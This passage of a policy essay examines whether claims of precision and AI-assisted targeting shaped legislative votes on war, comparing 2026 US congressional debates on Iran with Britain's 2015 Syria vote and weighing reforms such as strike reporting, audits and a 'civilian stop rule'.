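None of the arguments that news outlets reported from these debates concerned precision or AI. Tim Kaine, the Virginia Democrat behind many of the Senate resolutions, called the war unconstitutional because Iran had posed no imminent threat and Congress had not authorised it. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, quoted in CP24's *US House again passes resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran* (2026), cited American deaths and rising costs and said "this is a very unpopular war". Brian Mast, who led the opposition in the House, read out the names of 18 dead service members and called the operation a reckoning for Iran's attacks on Americans. Tim Sheehy of Montana argued in the Senate that a vote to withdraw would send the wrong message to the troops, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

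A few speeches come closer to the subject. In a speech on 25 March reproduced by Congress.wiki (2026), Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, called the opening attack a "stunning" display of American power and said it had struck more than 8,000 targets. He was describing the scale of the attack, not how well it had spared civilians. According to the Congressional Record, Chris Murphy of Connecticut mentioned the American dead and the cost of the war, then spoke of thousands of dead across the region. The debates ran for many hours, and somebody may have made an argument from precision that reporters did not quote. But if precision had been central to the case for the war, the war's supporters would probably have cited it more often.

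Members of Congress did discuss AI targeting elsewhere. At a hearing on 16 September, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Congress seems to have treated the software's accuracy as a matter for oversight, separate from whether the war should continue.

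### Britain's vote on Syria

The British government explicitly cited precision in its case for war. On 2 December 2015 the House of Commons voted by 397 to 223 to extend British air strikes against the Islamic State from Iraq to Syria. The prime minister, David Cameron, had told MPs that the Royal Air Force's Brimstone missile could hit small or moving targets with little damage to their surroundings, and that even the United States had nothing like it. He also said there had been no reports of civilian casualties from 15 months of British strikes in Iraq. Jeremy Corbyn, the leader of the opposition, warned that the bombing would kill innocent Syrians.

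Cameron's argument was partly about which weapon to use, since other countries were already bombing Syria and British missiles might have replaced less accurate ones. But MPs were also deciding whether Britain should bomb Syria at all, and the promise of few civilian deaths made that easier to accept. His claim about casualties depended on reports from places that few investigators could reach. In May 2018 the Ministry of Defence acknowledged for the first time that a British strike against the Islamic State had killed a civilian.

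The Brimstone missile probably did not decide the Commons vote for air strikes in Syria in late 2015. The air force already had Brimstone in August 2013, when the Commons rejected action against the Syrian government by 285 to 272. In 2015 the proposed target was the Islamic State, which had killed 130 people in Paris three weeks before the vote, and the UN Security Council had called on countries to act against it. Labour also let its MPs vote as they chose, and 66 of them supported the strikes. The missile's precision may have reassured MPs who were already inclined to vote yes.

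YouGov found that public support for British air strikes in Syria fell from 59 to 48 per cent in the run-up to the Commons vote of December 2015, but MPs approved the strikes by a large majority. British governments have no legal duty to hold such votes. Since the Iraq war of 2003 they have usually held one before major military action, though in April 2018 Theresa May's government joined strikes on Syrian chemical weapons sites without asking the Commons first.

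### Explanations that do without public approval

Governments that use force in secret may not need public consent. US drone strikes in Pakistan peaked in 2010, two years before Brennan publicly defended them as precise, so his defence can't have caused the rise in strikes. In August 2015, two years after the Commons had rejected action in Syria, a British drone killed a British member of the Islamic State there, and MPs learned of it the following month. Secrecy does not explain the Iran war well, because officials announced and boasted about it from the start. But they withheld the information voters would need to judge the strikes, including the Minab findings. Withholding such information does not make consent unnecessary, but it can keep bad news from reducing existing support.

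Party loyalty explains the votes in Congress much better than precision does. In the Senate on 4 March, 98 of 100 senators voted with their party's majority. On 19 November, 95 of 99 did, counting the two independents as Democrats. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* (2026) reports that only six members crossed party lines in the March House vote. It also rejects the common explanation that legislators avoid war votes to escape responsibility, because nearly half of Congress had voted to make Trump seek authorisation.

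NPR's *For a 2nd time, House approves resolution to end the war* (2026) reports that the Senate told Trump to withdraw in June, then reversed course on a separate resolution a day later, after he had criticised the first vote. Pressure from the president probably explains the reversal better than public opinion, which does not change overnight, although absences may have contributed. Bill Cassidy voted for withdrawal in June and Tillis in September, but neither was among the three Republicans who did so in November. However, party loyalty is partly a response to opinion. Republican members may have stayed with Trump because Republican voters did, and a belief in precision could be one reason those voters supported the war.

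The remaining explanation is that AI leads to more strikes by supplying more targets. If a force has $T$ targets ready and its leaders think $A$ strikes are politically acceptable, the number of strikes is roughly

$$N = \min(T, A)$$

Suppose there are 200 targets ($T$) and the public would approve up to 1,000 strikes ($A$). Software that raises $T$ to 800 quadruples the number of strikes without changing anyone's opinion. Public approval limits the number of strikes only when there are more than 1,000 targets.

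The supply of targets seems to have limited strikes in Gaza, given the Israeli claim that Gospel produced more targets in a day than analysts had in a year. In Iran, Maven supported almost all of the US strikes, and it and Claude turned weeks of planning into real-time operations, according to Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*. The pace of the first day in Iran could have depended on the public approval that leaders expected, but not on actual approval, because the public had not yet heard of the strikes.

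The supply of targets explains the scale of a campaign better than it explains the decision to start one. A long target list might tempt a leader to expect a short war, but the leader must still decide whether the war is worth the political risk. Belief in precision could raise $A$ while software raises $T$, in which case the two explanations would reinforce each other.

### Proposals to restore consent

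The simplest proposal is for governments to publish the date, place and estimated deaths of each strike, and whether an AI system helped select the target. In 2016 President Obama ordered annual public totals for strikes outside the main war zones, but President Trump revoked the requirement in 2019, so reformers would rather put such rules into law. Militaries object that detailed reports could reveal their sources and methods. Publishing the reports after a delay would partly address this objection, but the public would have to wait longer to judge the strikes.

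An independent audit would give legislators an error rate, which they have lacked in every debate described here. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended reviews after operations, and retesting or suspending AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability or legality. A defence bill before the House in 2026 would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports or materially influences target development. Military lawyers and commanders may object that outsiders can't safely see the intelligence behind a target, and that the software changes too quickly for an audit to stay accurate. Auditors with security clearances could address the first objection by reviewing the intelligence and publishing only the share of wrong targets. The second is harder to answer, because Central Command made dozens of changes to Maven in the months after Minab.

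Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule", based on a practice in software engineering. When an online service fails more often than its engineers have agreed to allow, they stop releasing new versions until they have understood and fixed the problem. Under his rule, credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the relevant AI system in comparable missions, start an independent review of the data and approvals, and require the government to explain publicly what part the system played. The rest of the campaign could continue without the software.

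A commander could object that such a rule would give the enemy a reason to fabricate deaths or place its forces beside schools. Suspending the software might also push tired staff back to slower, more error-prone methods. In a campaign of 1,000 strikes a day with one wrong target in every thousand, a rule triggered by any error would suspend the system on most days. Hudson's rule would avoid this because it applies only to grave harm, but someone would have to define grave harm before the war began. The Minab strike would surely have qualified. A pause would have been most useful in the first days after the strike, before other outdated entries could cause more deaths, which is also when commanders would have resisted it most.

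Other reformers want to close the gap that the Libya argument opened. The National Security Powers Act, a 2021 Senate bill, would have defined hostilities to include force used remotely, shortened the 60-day limit to 20 days and cut off funds for any operation that Congress had not approved by then. Its critics worry about halting operations in the middle of a fight. By the time of a speech on 30 April (Congressional Record, 2026), one senator had opposed every resolution on Iran because they would have halted operations "without any framework for what comes next". The senator was working on an authorisation for the war, which could have set limits on it while the fighting continued and required the Pentagon to report its targeting errors as a condition of approval.
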